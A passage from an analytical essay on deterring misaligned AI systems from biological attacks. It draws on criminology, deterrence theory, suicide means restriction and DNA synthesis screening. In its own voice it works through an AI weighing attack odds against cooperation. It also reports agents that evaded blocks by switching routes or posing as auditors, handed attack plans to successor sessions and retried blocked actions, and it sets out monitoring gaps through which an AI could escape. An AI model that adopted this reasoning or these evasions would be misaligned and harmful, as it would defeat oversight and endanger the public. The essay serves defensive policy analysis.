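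Criminologists have studied the link between the real and perceived risk of punishment. Gary Kleck and colleagues (2005) interviewed 1,500 residents of 54 large urban counties in the United States about the risk and severity of punishment, and compared the answers with official statistics. People in counties that punished more crime did not generally think punishment was more likely, swifter or more severe. Criminals' answers did not differ significantly from other people's, according to the Crime and Justice Research Alliance. *Arrested Development* reports that several other tests also found no link. If the same were true of AI systems, a country could double its defences without deterring any more attacks.

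Robert Apel's reviews of the research are less bleak. In *Sanctions, Perceptions, and Crime*, Apel concludes that people know the law imperfectly but notice changes in enforcement, especially of behaviour that matters to them. Young people and offenders also know the penalties for common offences such as cannabis use better than the general public does. These findings are compatible with Kleck's, because someone may not know whether their county is stricter than the next one and still notice police cars outside the bar where they drink.

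Like the drinker and unlike the average resident, an AI planning an attack would have a reason to look into the defences. It could also read far more than any offender. But it would lack the experience that makes offenders' estimates more accurate, because biological attacks are so rare that it would have almost no examples of success or failure to learn from.

### Deterred by luck

An AI can also overrate the defences. If the real p is 0.40 but the AI believes it is 0.20, it values an attack at 20 − 16 = 4 and cooperates. With an accurate estimate, it would value the attack at 28 and go ahead.

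This error seems to be rarer than overconfidence. Kaddour and colleagues found that 62% of predictions about failed repairs gave a chance of success of 70% or more, while only 11% of predictions about successful repairs gave a chance below 30%. Claude Opus 4.5 was one exception. Three-quarters of the way through its tasks, it estimated its chance of success at 17% on average, but it succeeded in 27% of them. Its confidence had fallen about as much in runs that succeeded as in runs that failed, so the drop did little to show which runs would fail.

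An AI that holds back only because it overestimates the defences can stop holding back without warning. A newspaper might report that a stockpile had expired, or a newer model might estimate better. Until then, officials would see no attacks and could easily conclude that the defences were strong enough. The AI wouldn't discover its mistake from experience either, because it would never have tried an attack. Similarly, in Barkan's second experiment, a model that declined a job offer never learned whether it would have succeeded at the job.

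Making AI systems better at judging their chances therefore reduces attacks only if the defences are actually strong. An overconfident AI that would have attacked will cooperate once it recognises that the true p is 0.05, but an AI that was holding back because it underestimated p will attack once it recognises that the true value is 0.40.

### What a failed attack costs, and whether it corrects the mistake

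In the running example, an AI whose attack fails ends up 30 worse off than if it had cooperated, because it loses 20 and forgoes a gain of 10. The failed attack also harms people in ways that aren't included in the AI's calculation. An outbreak kills people, and it uses up masks and medicines, so a second attempt soon afterwards may face weaker defences. A government might also blame a rival state for the outbreak.

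Failed attacks should at least lower the AI's estimate of its chance of success, but how quickly depends on how firmly it holds that estimate. Suppose the AI treats its belief that p is 0.35 as if it had already watched ten attempts, 3.5 of which succeeded. After four failures its estimate is 3.5/14, or 0.25, and attacking no longer looks better than cooperating. If each attack really has a 0.05 chance of success, there is a 19% chance that at least one of those four succeeds. If the AI gave its belief the weight of only two attempts, one failure would be enough to stop it, whereas with the weight of a hundred it would take forty.

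The AI also has to learn about the failure and draw the right conclusion. Developers would probably shut down the copy that failed, and a new copy may never learn what happened to it. A copy that did find out might blame a detail of the plan and expect a revised plan to work. Human offenders who escape arrest tend to lower their estimate of the risk, and an AI whose attempt failed unnoticed might likewise conclude that trying again was safe.

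An AI may learn little from early setbacks in a long attack. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, asked agents for their confidence at every step of long web searches. When they compared successful runs with failed ones, the agent had been more confident in the successful run about 85% of the time at the end of the search, but no more than 60% of the time halfway through. Agents often abandoned one line of search for another, so a run that started badly could still succeed. An attacker in the same position might reasonably keep going after the defences had already beaten it.

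Some agents keep going even when they recognise that an approach isn't working. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026), agents judged their search results accurately but rarely acted on the judgement. After five useless results in a row, the small model Qwen3-8B stopped searching and gave an answer on only 1 of 292 questions. In similar small agents, each further useless result slightly lowered the chance of stopping. When the researchers enforced a stopping rule, each further useless result raised that chance by 15 to 17 percentage points.

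## Punishment and denial against a system that ignores costs

*Deterrence and Defense* (Snyder, 1961) separates two aims that Cold War strategists had to choose between when selecting weapons. Deterrence influences an enemy's intentions by presenting losses and risks that outweigh the gain. If it fails, defence limits the damage by countering the enemy's capabilities. The threat of nuclear retaliation might deter an invasion very well, but it would not protect anyone once an invasion had begun.

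Snyder had introduced the terms "denial" and "punishment" in a monograph two years earlier. In his account, an enemy considers how much it wants its objective, what each possible response would cost it, how likely each response is, and whether it could win anyway. Punishment mainly raises the cost, which is L in the incentive argument's rule, and denial mainly lowers the chance of winning, which is p. NATO relied heavily on punishment. Yamashita writes in *Glenn Snyder's Deterrence Theory and NATO's Deterrence Strategy during the Cold War* that one of its main problems was making the American threat credible.

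Against a system that gives little weight to costs, raising L achieves much less than lowering p. Suppose developers make failure five times as bad for the AI in the running example, so that L rises from 20 to 100. A planner's break-even chance of success rises from 0.25 to 0.55, so the planner no longer attacks even at the undefended p of 0.40. But if a system gives the penalty a twentieth of its full weight, its break-even chance rises only from about 0.11 to 0.14, and it still attacks. Cutting p to 0.05 would deter both systems, provided they noticed the change.

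### What a threat needs in order to work

Thomas Schelling's *Arms and Influence* (1966) describes a threat as a way of giving someone a choice. The other side must hear the threat, understand which act would trigger it, believe that the penalty would follow, and be able to avoid the penalty by complying. A guard who says he will shoot if an intruder takes another step is also promising not to shoot if the intruder stops, since otherwise the intruder would have no reason to stop.

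People can gain an advantage by failing to meet these conditions. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Schelling observed that threats are of little use against someone who can't hear or understand them, or who has a reputation for losing control. Some people cultivate such a reputation. An AI that loses track of a warning halfway through a long task gains the same advantage without planning to.

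Developers can make sure an AI receives a threat by putting it in the instructions, but it is harder to make the AI believe it. Carlsmith discusses this problem for promises of reward, and the same reasoning applies to threats. An AI has reason to doubt developers who control almost everything it sees. As he understands it, Anthropic once offered to deploy a model if it revealed its true goal, and did not follow through. He suggests keeping one channel of communication that nobody ever uses to deceive the AI.

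The last condition, that compliance brings safety, is easy to overlook. Suppose a developer announces that it will retrain any model found to have harmful goals. A model that already has such goals can't avoid retraining by behaving well, because the penalty depends on its goals rather than its behavior. It can only hide its goals or act before anyone finds them. The announcement therefore lowers S, the value of cooperating, and may make an attack more attractive.

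### Shutdown, retraining and loss of resources

Shutting down an AI is less clear-cut than executing a person, because a developer can stop one running copy, withdraw the model from service, or delete the model's weights, the stored numbers from which every copy runs. A copy that cares about finishing its own task loses something if the developer stops it early, but one that cares about the model as a whole may lose almost nothing if only that copy is stopped. In either case, a copy that is about to finish has little left to lose, as with some of the Hugging Face agents that gave up their runs when they had nearly used up their budgets.

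Threatening to delete every copy if one misbehaves would partly solve this problem, but only if the offending copy cares what happens to the others. Carrying out the threat would also punish copies that had done nothing wrong, and a copy that expected another to misbehave would lose its own reason to cooperate.

The threat of shutdown can work even if an AI doesn't value self-preservation for its own sake. An AI with almost any long-term goal has a reason to keep running, since it can't pursue the goal once it is shut down. A myopic system lacks that reason, though it may still resist a shutdown that would interrupt its current task.

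Retraining threatens an AI's goals more than its existence. An AI has reason to avoid retraining if it wants its present goals to guide its successor's behaviour. Such an AI must look beyond its current task and care what a changed version of itself will do.

A person who leaves prison may remember it and want to avoid going back, but a retrained model usually has no memory of its training. Retraining changes behaviour by adjusting the model's weights directly, so if it succeeds, it can reform a system that the threat of retraining would not deter. It can also fail by teaching the model to hide the behaviour that developers penalised.

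A fine works only if the offender has something to lose and will still exist to notice the loss. Developers could take away an AI's computing budget, its access to tools or a payment they had promised it. But an AI that starts each session afresh has no savings. If it did have an account, somebody would have to decide which copies shared it, and an AI that could copy itself elsewhere might leave the debt behind. Removing tools has an advantage over taking money because it makes the AI's next attempt at misconduct harder, whether or not the AI minds the loss.

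Routinely using the heaviest penalty also weakens deterrence against worse offences. The economist George Stigler pointed out in 1970 that if the law hangs people for minor assault as well as for murder, an assailant has no reason to stop short of murder. Similarly, if a developer deletes models for lying, a model that has already lied faces no greater penalty for attempting something far worse. Graduated penalties avoid this, but only for an AI that can tell the levels apart and cares about the difference.

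### The case against threatening AI systems

Carlsmith thinks developers should be very wary of punishment even where it might work. He defines a threat as an action that developers would take only, or mainly, because the AI doesn't want it. Updating a model's weights to correct bad behaviour is not a threat in this sense. By the same test, neither is shutting down a dangerous system to protect people.

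Carlsmith's moral objection starts from the possibility that AIs are moral patients, beings whose interests count for their own sake. Developers would then be creating such beings, shaping their motives and restricting their options, largely to serve human purposes. He already finds this troubling, and thinks that also threatening them would be worse, especially if they had no fair way to decline to take part. He argues that any punishment should at least meet the standards people apply to each other. It should be limited, humane and proportionate, and take account of the offender's state of mind. He adds that human criminal justice may itself be too low a standard.

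The prudential objection concerns what happens when powerful agents threaten each other. Carrying out a threat means deliberately making things worse by another agent's standards, even when this no longer serves any other purpose. Carlsmith thinks a future full of such acts would be about the worst possible outcome, for people as well as for AIs, and he doesn't want humans to be the ones who introduce threats into their relationship with AIs. He acknowledges that the game theory is complicated and that this is only his current view.

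An AI might also adopt a policy of ignoring threats, reasoning that people would have no motive to threaten an agent that never gives in. Severe penalties would then cause suffering or conflict without restraining the AI.

The prudential objection is strongest for AIs that could one day retaliate or make threats of their own, while the moral objection is arguably strongest for the systems that punishment deters least. Courts often excuse people who couldn't understand or control what they were doing, and an erratic or confused AI might have a similar excuse. Punishing such an AI does harm if it can suffer, and probably deters nothing. The moral objection disappears if the AI can't suffer, but then it may have no reason to fear the penalty.

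Milder sanctions are easier to defend. Carlsmith is more open to withholding a benefit that developers had offered in return for cooperation. He compares this to not paying a plumber who tried to steal from you, which is very different from hurting him. He grants that the line between the two may be hard to draw in some cases.

Withholding benefits can also be more effective than punishment of the same size. In the running example, a penalty of 10 for failure raises L from 20 to 30 and the break-even chance of success from 0.25 to about 0.31. A payment of 10 for cooperating raises S from 10 to 20 and the break-even chance to about 0.33. The payment has a larger effect because the AI gives it up whenever it attacks, but suffers the penalty only if the attack fails. A reckless system that ignored penalties might still want the payment. To influence a myopic system, the payment would have to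 come soon, which fits Carlsmith's view that short-term rewards are easier for developers to set up and make credible.

### Certainty, severity and impulsive offenders

Criminologists have long studied which penalties deter people who don't think far ahead. Daniel Nagin's review *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) found little evidence that lengthening already long prison sentences prevents enough crime to justify the cost. It found much more consistent evidence that raising the chance of being caught deters crime, and this chance mattered more than the severity of the punishment.

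Discounting explains part of this. To an offender who cares 20% less about each successive year, a ten-year sentence beginning today is as bad as about 4.5 undiscounted years, and a twenty-year sentence about 4.9. Doubling the sentence therefore adds only 11% to the penalty he feels, whereas doubling the chance of conviction doubles the penalty he expects.

In *The Deterrence Effect of Prison*, David Lee and Justin McCrary used Florida arrest records to compare offending just before and just after people turned 18, when punishment becomes much harsher. If young offenders took the longer sentences seriously, offending should have dropped sharply at that birthday. It fell by only about 2%, which was statistically indistinguishable from no change.

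In a 2001 study, *Integrating Celerity, Impulsivity, and Extralegal Sanction Threats into a Model of General Deterrence*, Nagin and Greg Pogarsky collected 252 survey responses to a drink-driving scenario that varied the certainty, severity and speed of punishment. Respondents were less willing to drive when punishment was more certain or more severe, but the effect of certainty was more robust. Severity mattered less to people who were more focused on the present. Varying the speed made no clear difference, which weakens the case for faster punishment as the answer to myopia.

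In 2003, Nagin and Pogarsky published an experiment that measured real cheating rather than what people said they would do, such as drive home drunk. Participants could cheat on a trivia quiz to earn a cash bonus. Fewer cheated when detection was more likely, but harsher consequences did not have this effect. People who focused on the present cheated more. Nagin and Pogarsky's *Time and Punishment* (2004) distinguished people who consider a delayed penalty and discount it from people who act before considering it at all. A larger or earlier penalty might restrain the first group but would have no effect on the second.

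Impulsive people are sometimes easier to deter than others. Bradley Wright and colleagues (2004) used data from a New Zealand study that had followed about a thousand people from birth and asked them at age 26 about their offending and how likely they thought they were to be caught. The perceived risk had its largest effect on people with low self-control. A likely reason is that people with strong self-control seldom consider crime, so there is little crime for the threat to prevent. AI systems could show the same pattern if training left them with few inhibitions but a strong interest in passing their tests.

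Hawaii tried to apply these ideas with a probation programme called HOPE, in which a failed drug test led to a few days in jail almost at once. In a randomised trial that Angela Hawken and Mark Kleiman reported in 2009, 21% of HOPE probationers were arrested within a year, compared with 47% of those on ordinary probation. A larger trial by Pamela Lattimore and colleagues (2016), with more than 1,500 people in four other places, found no overall reduction in arrests. Quick and certain penalties may help some impulsive people, but they are not a dependable remedy.

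The findings about certainty agree with the blackmail experiment, in which models misbehaved less as the stated chance of an audit rose. A high chance of detection may be difficult to provide. In Carlsmith's example, an AI needs five bad actions to escape and overseers check one action in a thousand, so they have a 99.5% chance of missing all five. An AI could also finish before anyone responded to a check, perhaps by acting overnight. Developers also can't assume that an AI fears any particular penalty, whereas human offenders already fear prison.

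### Repeated attempts against a barrier

Denial, like a locked door, can stop even an attacker who has never thought about it, which no threat of punishment can do. It is less reassuring if the attacker can keep trying.

If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. By the fourteenth attempt, at least one success is more likely than not. Defenders would have to cut the chance per attempt to about 0.26% to hold the total risk over 20 attempts to 5%.

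A planner that expects to lose by failing would not make those 20 attempts. A system that ignores the cost of failure might, so the reason it is hard to deter also makes it harder to block. The calculation overstates the danger, though, where failures have a common cause. If a door is too strong for a burglar's crowbar, it will be too strong on the twentieth night as well. The 5% may then describe a defender's uncertainty about the door and not a fresh chance each time. The following examples all start from the same 5% chance on the first attempt:

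| What the 5% means | Chance of success within 20 attempts |
|---|---|
| One barrier in 20 has a flaw that works every time | 5% |
| One barrier in 10 has a flaw that works half the time | 10% |
| Every attempt has an independent 5% chance | 64% |
| The chance rises by one percentage point after each failure | 96% |

Biological defences include both consistent and variable parts. A respirator that fits and filters properly works by the same physical process every day, so an attack it stops once should fail again if repeated. But whether people wear their respirators depends on how tired, frightened or sceptical they are, and an inspector who catches a suspicious order one day may miss a similar one on another. Because of this human variation, each attempt gives a persistent attacker something closer to an independent chance of success.

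A failed attempt may also show an attacker which control stopped it, so the next attempt can avoid that control, as in the last row of the table. Carlsmith imagines a skilled robber who is hired to protect a painting and realises that there are far too many ways to steal it for him to block them all. One attacker's failure is also weak evidence that another will fail, because the second may think of something the first did not. People who have faced several false alarms may stop cooperating with the defences.

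The best response to repeated attempts is to prevent the next one. Suppose each attempt has a 5% chance of success, and after each failure there is a 50% chance that developers find the system and stop it permanently. Even with no other limit on the number of attempts, the chance that it ever succeeds is 0.05/(1 − 0.95 × 0.5), or about 9.5%. If developers stop it after only 10% of failures, that chance rises to about 34%.

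Shutting down an AI prevents further attempts even if the AI doesn't care about survival, just as imprisonment keeps a burglar out of houses whether or not he minds prison. But this assumes that developers stop every copy likely to try again. If they stop one copy while a thousand others face the same situation, the number of attempts hardly changes.

### Resilience without a calculating adversary

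Sherwood-Randall and colleagues argue that denial and punishment are no longer enough against biological threats, because attackers may be hard to identify and willing to take risks. They propose an alternative, deterrence by resilience, in which a country limits the effects of an attack and recovers from it quickly. Adversaries should then lose confidence that an attack would succeed, spread or bring them a strategic advantage. This is close to denial in Snyder's sense, because it deters by lowering what the attacker expects to gain.

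A system that never considers the aftermath has no such confidence to undermine. It would also lack restraints that have helped in the past. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues observe that states able to make biological weapons have mostly chosen not to, because they feared condemnation or the disease spreading to their own people. An AI with no body and no interest in its reputation might disregard both.

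The case for resilience as a defence still holds, because most of it doesn't depend on an enemy that weighs costs. The same Harvard team counts accidental actors among its threats, such as a well-meaning researcher whose work goes wrong, and nobody can deter an accident. Its definition of resilience also covers natural outbreaks. COVID-19 caused at least 7 million reported deaths and, by the International Monetary Fund's estimate, $13.8 trillion in lost output through 2024. Better detection and faster vaccine production would reduce such losses whether the next outbreak came from an animal, a laboratory or an AI.

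Attribution, or working out who or what caused an outbreak, loses more of its value against a system that ignores costs. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues want potential attackers to expect exposure and punishment. Even against a careful planner, exposure has come slowly. Investigators took nearly twenty years to trace the 1979 anthrax outbreak at Sverdlovsk to an accident at a Soviet weapons plant, and about seven to attribute the 2001 anthrax letters to Bruce Ivins. Newer tools are more promising. In a 2020 competition, a machine-learning system identified the right laboratory for 81.9% of a set of engineered DNA sequences, although such tools can identify only laboratories whose work appears in their training data.

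Against a system that ignores costs, attribution is useful mainly because it lets people stop the source before it tries again, a use that Sherwood-Randall and colleagues also list. Speed therefore matters more than it would for punishment. A verdict after seven years can still support a threat against a patient government, but it would come far too late to prevent an AI's second attempt.

Other biosecurity researchers match the method to the attacker. In *Disincentivizing Bioweapons* (Paxton, 2024), a collection of essays on how to make such weapons unattractive to states, Jaime Yassif, Shayna Korol and Angela Kane recommend changing states' intentions through transparency, attribution and accountability. For groups outside government, whose motives are often harder to influence this way, their essay recommends limiting capabilities. By this reasoning, an AI that doesn't weigh costs would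 belong with the second group, however capable it is.

Another contributor, Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, doubts that denial deters even actors who weigh costs. She argues that biological defences are generally weak, and that a country relying on them as its main deterrent may encourage states and terrorists to seek the weapons it hopes to discourage. Her objection applies more to publicity about defences than to the defences themselves. If governments describe weak defences as a deterrent, an actor who weighs costs may see through the claim, and an AI system that never assesses defences will not notice it. Spending the same effort on equipment that works would at least block some attempts by either.

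## Lessons from restricting access to lethal means

Barriers can save lives without changing what the person facing them wants. The best evidence for this comes from suicide prevention. Several governments have made a common method of suicide less deadly or harder to reach, which public health researchers call means restriction. It does not treat despair or threaten a penalty, which would mean little to someone who intends to die. Many of these changes have known dates and took place in countries that record deaths by method, so researchers can compare deaths before and after. Steeg, Ledden and colleagues (2025), in *Effectiveness of suicide means restriction*, brought together 20 reviews covering 179 studies in 32 countries. They rated 12 of the reviews as critically low in quality, often because the reviewers had not registered a plan in advance or listed the studies they left out.

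People in a suicidal crisis are in distress and need care. The comparison with a misaligned AI concerns only how a barrier works when the motive behind an act stays the same.

### Britain's safer gas

Household gas in Britain used to be poisonous, and in the early 1960s it was involved in more than 40% of suicides in England and Wales. From the late 1950s the gas industry gradually switched to cheaper and much less toxic gas. It did so for commercial reasons, which gave researchers a natural experiment.

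Norman Kreitman's *The Coal Gas Story* (1976) compared suicide rates with the falling toxicity of the gas supply and attributed the decline in suicide largely to the safer gas. *The British Gas Suicide Story and Its Criminological Implications* (1988), by Ronald Clarke and Pat Mayhew, covered a longer period. Annual suicides in England and Wales fell from 5,714 in 1963 to 3,693 in 1975, while suicide was becoming more common in most other European countries. Clarke and Mayhew concluded that few of the people who could no longer use gas had switched to another method.

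*An Urgent Need to Restrict Access to Pesticides Based on Human Lethality* overstates the British evidence when it describes the decline as happening without any compensating rise in other methods. *Association Between Means Restriction of Poison and Method-Specific Suicide Rates*, a systematic review, includes an estimate that suicide by other methods rose by 28% in England and Wales. Total suicides there still fell by a third between 1962–63 and 1970–71. In Scotland, suicide by gas fell by 95% between 1962 and 1975, but total suicides fell by only 10%. Gas had accounted for nearly half of Scottish suicides, so the total would have fallen by more than 40% if nothing else had changed.

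Steeg and colleagues report that after domestic gas became safer, suicide by other methods rose in eight countries, fell in two and did not change in three. Where it rose, some people may have switched methods, or other methods may have been becoming more common anyway. Death counts can't separate these explanations, because they don't show what any one person would have done otherwise.

If restricting access to a method reduces suicide, total suicide should rise when a new method becomes available. *Suicide epidemics* tested this separately for men and women in two periods in England and Wales and one in Taiwan. Total suicide rose in five of the six cases as a new method spread. Among men in England and Wales between 1919 and 1935, deaths by the new method rose from 1.1 to 8.5 per 100,000, while deaths by all other methods fell only from 21.0 to 20.1. If people had only switched methods,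 deaths by other methods would have fallen by about 7.4 per 100,000 instead of 0.9.

### Sri Lanka's pesticide bans

In 1995 Sri Lanka had one of the highest suicide rates in the world, about 47 per 100,000 people, and most of the deaths involved pesticides. The government withdrew the most toxic products in stages during the 1990s. By 2005 the rate had fallen to 24. David Gunnell and colleagues counted about 19,800 fewer suicides in 1996–2005 than in the previous ten years (*The Impact of Pesticide Regulations on Suicide in Sri Lanka*, 2007).

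According to *Policymaking ‘under the radar’*, regulation matched the decline more closely than employment, divorce, civil conflict or overall pesticide use did. The paper also lists other possible causes, including better transport and medical treatment. These may well have saved some of the same people as regulation, since someone who has taken a less toxic product has more time to reach a hospital.

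Further bans between 2008 and 2011 allowed a stricter test. *Suicide prevention through means restriction* projected the 2001–10 trend forward and compared it with the deaths that followed. Between 2011 and 2015, pesticide suicides fell from 8.5 to 4.2 per 100,000, while other suicides rose from 9.9 to 10.1, offsetting only about 5% of the fall. The paper had no similar country without a ban as a comparison, so other changes in those years could explain part of the result.

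The bans seem to have reduced deaths much more than attempts. *Vendor-based restrictions on pesticide sales to prevent pesticide self-poisoning* notes that pesticide self-poisoning was still the most common form of self-harm in rural Sri Lanka after deaths had fallen. In Samoa, suicides rose when a highly toxic pesticide arrived and fell after the government banned it, but suicide attempts did not follow the same pattern. In both countries, the benefit was nearly all a blocking effect, meaning that people continued to harm themselves but more of them survived.

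Results elsewhere are less consistent. Steeg and colleagues report that in the better recent studies, bans reduced total suicide by 7 to 45%. However, *Preventing suicide by restricting access to Highly Hazardous Pesticides (HHPs)* describes earlier research in which total suicide did not change in India and results from rich countries were mixed.

### Bridge barriers and people who were stopped

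Barriers at bridges and similar places have the largest measured effects. One high-quality review that Steeg and colleagues include pooled 12 studies and found that deaths at the protected sites fell by 91% (plausible range 73 to 97%). Ten reviews drew on the same 22 studies, so the evidence is narrower than the number of reviews suggests.

It is harder to tell whether deaths move to other places. One analysis found 44% more deaths a year at nearby sites, although Steeg and colleagues think the 86% fall at the protected sites offset this. Another found no statistically significant increase, but its estimate was a 46% rise, with a range from a 16% fall to a 154% rise, so considerable displacement remains possible.

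Richard Seiden's *Where Are They Now?* (1978) traced 515 people who had been stopped from jumping off the Golden Gate Bridge between 1937 and 1971. About 94% were still alive or had died of natural causes.

This is the best-known evidence that a suicidal impulse can pass, but it does not isolate the effect of delay. People whom a passer-by or police officer could stop may have been less certain that they wanted to die than those who died. Unlike a fence alone, being stopped also brings attention and sometimes treatment. A few per cent of the group later died by suicide, a far higher rate than in the general population.

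A suicide barrier could be worthwhile even if the impulse never passed. *Analysis of the Cost Effectiveness of a Suicide Barrier* deliberately assumed that everyone the barrier stopped would attempt suicide by another method. It counted only the lives that would be saved by the lower fatality rate of those other methods.

### Why restriction can work

*Controlling Access to Suicide Means* explains how restricting access to lethal means can reduce deaths even when a person's reasons for suicide remain. Suicidal crises are usually short, and people may prefer one method and not switch to another if it is unavailable. Delay can also help someone survive the most dangerous period and give others time to help. Those who do switch are more likely to survive if the alternative is less lethal.

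The same reasoning applies to attacks. If a barrier closes one route completely, N × s × r attacks still succeed, where N is the number of attempts it stops, s is the share of attackers who switch to another route, and r is that route's chance of success. Suppose the barrier stops 100 attempts that each had a 40% chance of success, so 40 would have succeeded without it. If half the attackers give up and the rest switch to a route that works 10% of the time, 5 succeed. If all of them switch to that route, 10 succeed. If all of them switch to a route as good as the first, 40 succeed, the same number as without the barrier.

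### Impulses that end and impulses that return

An AI's impulse can be shorter than a person's. Some agents retain nothing between sessions, so a plan that depends on a parcel arriving next week may end long before then. Controls on physical supplies are a good way to outlast a brief impulse because obtaining supplies is slow compared with computation.

However, a delay doesn't remove whatever produced the impulse. If a model forms a harmful plan in one session out of 10,000, and its developer runs 100,000 sessions a day, it will form about ten such plans a day. A day's delay might outlast all of today's plans, but about ten more would begin tomorrow. A person who survives a crisis may recover, whereas the next copy of a model starts from the same weights and may meet the same task. The closest equivalent to recovery is for the developer to retrain the model or change the task that provoked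 the plan.

A plan can also outlast the session that produced it, as when the agents that attacked Hugging Face handed work on to their successors. Developers who want impulses to pass therefore need to check what agents leave in shared files and memory, and sometimes erase it. Erasing notes has a drawback, since such notes also help agents with legitimate long tasks.

Retries weaken a barrier further when failure has no consequences for the attacker, because a small chance of success on each attempt adds up. Most of the people Seiden traced did not go on to die by suicide, but some AI agents have repeated blocked actions thousands of times.

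### Substitutes

People may be attached to a method out of familiarity or fear. AI agents have shown less attachment. The Gemini agents that probed Epoch AI's website switched routes whenever researchers blocked them. For such an agent, s is close to 1, so the benefit of a barrier depends almost entirely on how good the next route is.

Sri Lanka banned the more toxic pesticides and let farmers keep using the less toxic ones. Suicide attempts continued, but with products that killed fewer people. This suggests that biological controls could concentrate on the few materials and services that make a catastrophe possible, and leave ordinary laboratory work alone. If a blocked AI stole money through a computer attack instead, that would be harmful, but much better than a pandemic. Criminologists have studied this kind of displacement in detail for burglary and other crimes.

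### Delay and supervision

A delay gives people time to intervene only if someone knows they need to. A barrier that slows an agent for six hours overnight may achieve nothing if nobody reads the log until the next day.

Barriers are therefore more useful if they also alert someone to attempts to get past them. A buyer whose order is refused can try another supplier, but if the first supplier also calls the buyer's employer, the employer can use the delay to intervene. This can work whether the buyer is patient, impulsive or confused.

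### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Laboratories often order custom DNA, and its suppliers can act as a checkpoint of this kind. *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026) describes them as the last checkpoint before a dangerous molecule exists. This checkpoint matters particularly for an AI because it is one of the points where a plan on a computer has to become a physical object.

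Gammack, in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, describes how a DNA supplier screens orders. The company checks each order for sequences associated with pathogens, toxins or other biological risks. If it finds one, it investigates the customer, their institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. US government guidance in ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening* also recommends keeping records of transfers of such sequences.

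Sequence screening gives the same result whether a terrorist ordered a dangerous sequence, a student copied it by mistake or an AI wanted it to finish a task. Gammack mentions accidental requests as well as malicious ones. An AI that ignores penalties, overestimates its chances or thinks it is in a simulation still can't get the DNA from a supplier that refuses to make it.

The check on the customer is more vulnerable to deception. An agent can invent an innocent purpose, much as the Gemini agents posed as auditors, so suppliers need to verify the buyer's identity as well as ask about the purpose. The June 2026 open letter *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* also claims that awareness of traceability "itself deters misuse". That would not deter a system with no concern for later consequences, but the records would still help investigators find the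 source and stop a second order.

### The law in late 2026

For most of its history, DNA screening in the United States was voluntary. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes a national policy, issued by the White House on 5 November 2026, that partly changed this. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must use screening tools verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), check their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.

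The machines must refuse any job that a verified screening tool has not authorised, except for limited offline use under conditions NIST has verified. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be barred from receiving more for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

The policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals. A supplier with both covered and private customers may decide to screen everyone, but one with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening and may win business by accepting orders that its competitors refuse. A future administration could also revise the policy, and NIST may not get the funding its work depends on.

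Congress could close the main gap. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* describes a Senate bill, S. 3741, that would require screening by every supplier selling to American customers, with audits and adversarial tests. NTI wants lawmakers to combine it with a House bill, H.R. 10197, and pass the result early in the next Congress. As of mid-November 2026, neither bill had become law.

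Other gaps would remain. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University described several to *Science*, according to 王 (2026) in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*. Gronvall noted that the rules don't apply outside the United States or cover the many machines already in laboratories, and that people can alter DNA without ordering it. Esvelt welcomed the policy as a start but worried that someone could spread purchases across suppliers. Gammack adds that AI tools can design sequences that keep a dangerous function without resembling anything on a list, which makes similarity checks less reliable.

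Outside the United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom and New Zealand have made screening part of their biosecurity policy. But in *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026) find that many suppliers, particularly in poorer countries, have no explicit duty to screen. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) suggests that American rules could spread through trade, since foreign suppliers would have to follow them to sell to American customers.

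### How much a partial checkpoint can do

The share of suppliers that screen orders matters more against a persistent buyer than against a cautious one. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) want more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and want policies that keep attackers unsure which suppliers might let an order through. Suppose exactly 80% screen and never miss a dangerous order, and a buyer approaches suppliers at random. The buyer has a 20% chance of starting with one that does not screen. If refusals have no consequences and the buyer tries ten suppliers, the chance of finding at least one that does not screen rises to 89%. If the first refusal leads the authorities to stop the buyer, the chance stays at 20%.

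Uncertainty about which suppliers screen orders might deter a planner trying to avoid exposure, but it would hardly slow an agent that tries every supplier in turn. Against that agent, requiring suppliers to report flagged orders would probably help more than keeping secret which ones screen, provided someone reads the reports quickly and can trace each order to the system behind it.

The suicide evidence also gives reason to expect less from screening than Britain achieved by changing its gas supply, which reached every connected household and required no one's judgement. Screening is more like licensing, because a person or a program decides whether each buyer may have the product. Steeg and colleagues report that banning pesticides worked better than licensing them. Banning synthetic DNA wouldn't make sense because so much medicine depends on it, so suppliers will have to keep making those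 decisions and will sometimes get them wrong. Gronvall considers screening necessary but only one tool among many, and also wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness.

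## Lessons from situational crime prevention

Ronald Clarke, who co-wrote the study of Britain's safer gas, applied the same idea to crime in general. He proposed changing the places and objects that make particular crimes easy, an approach he called situational crime prevention. Many criminologists of the 1970s instead looked for the causes of crime in an offender's upbringing, poverty or character. Evidence-Based Policing's *Refresher* quotes Clarke's 1983 definition, in which the measures reduce opportunities for crime and increase its risks "as perceived by a wide range of offenders". This definition assumes that offenders notice risks, which a non-strategic AI may not do. But some of the measures work on people who have given the risks almost no thought.

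West Germany provided an accidental example when it allowed police, from 1980, to fine motorcyclists on the spot for riding without a helmet. In *Motorcycle Theft, Helmet Legislation and Displacement* (1989), Pat Mayhew, Clarke and David Elliott reported that motorcycle thefts fell from about 153,000 in 1980 to 54,000 in 1986. A thief who planned ahead could bring a helmet, so the law probably stopped mainly people who would have stolen a motorcycle on impulse.

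### Twenty-five techniques

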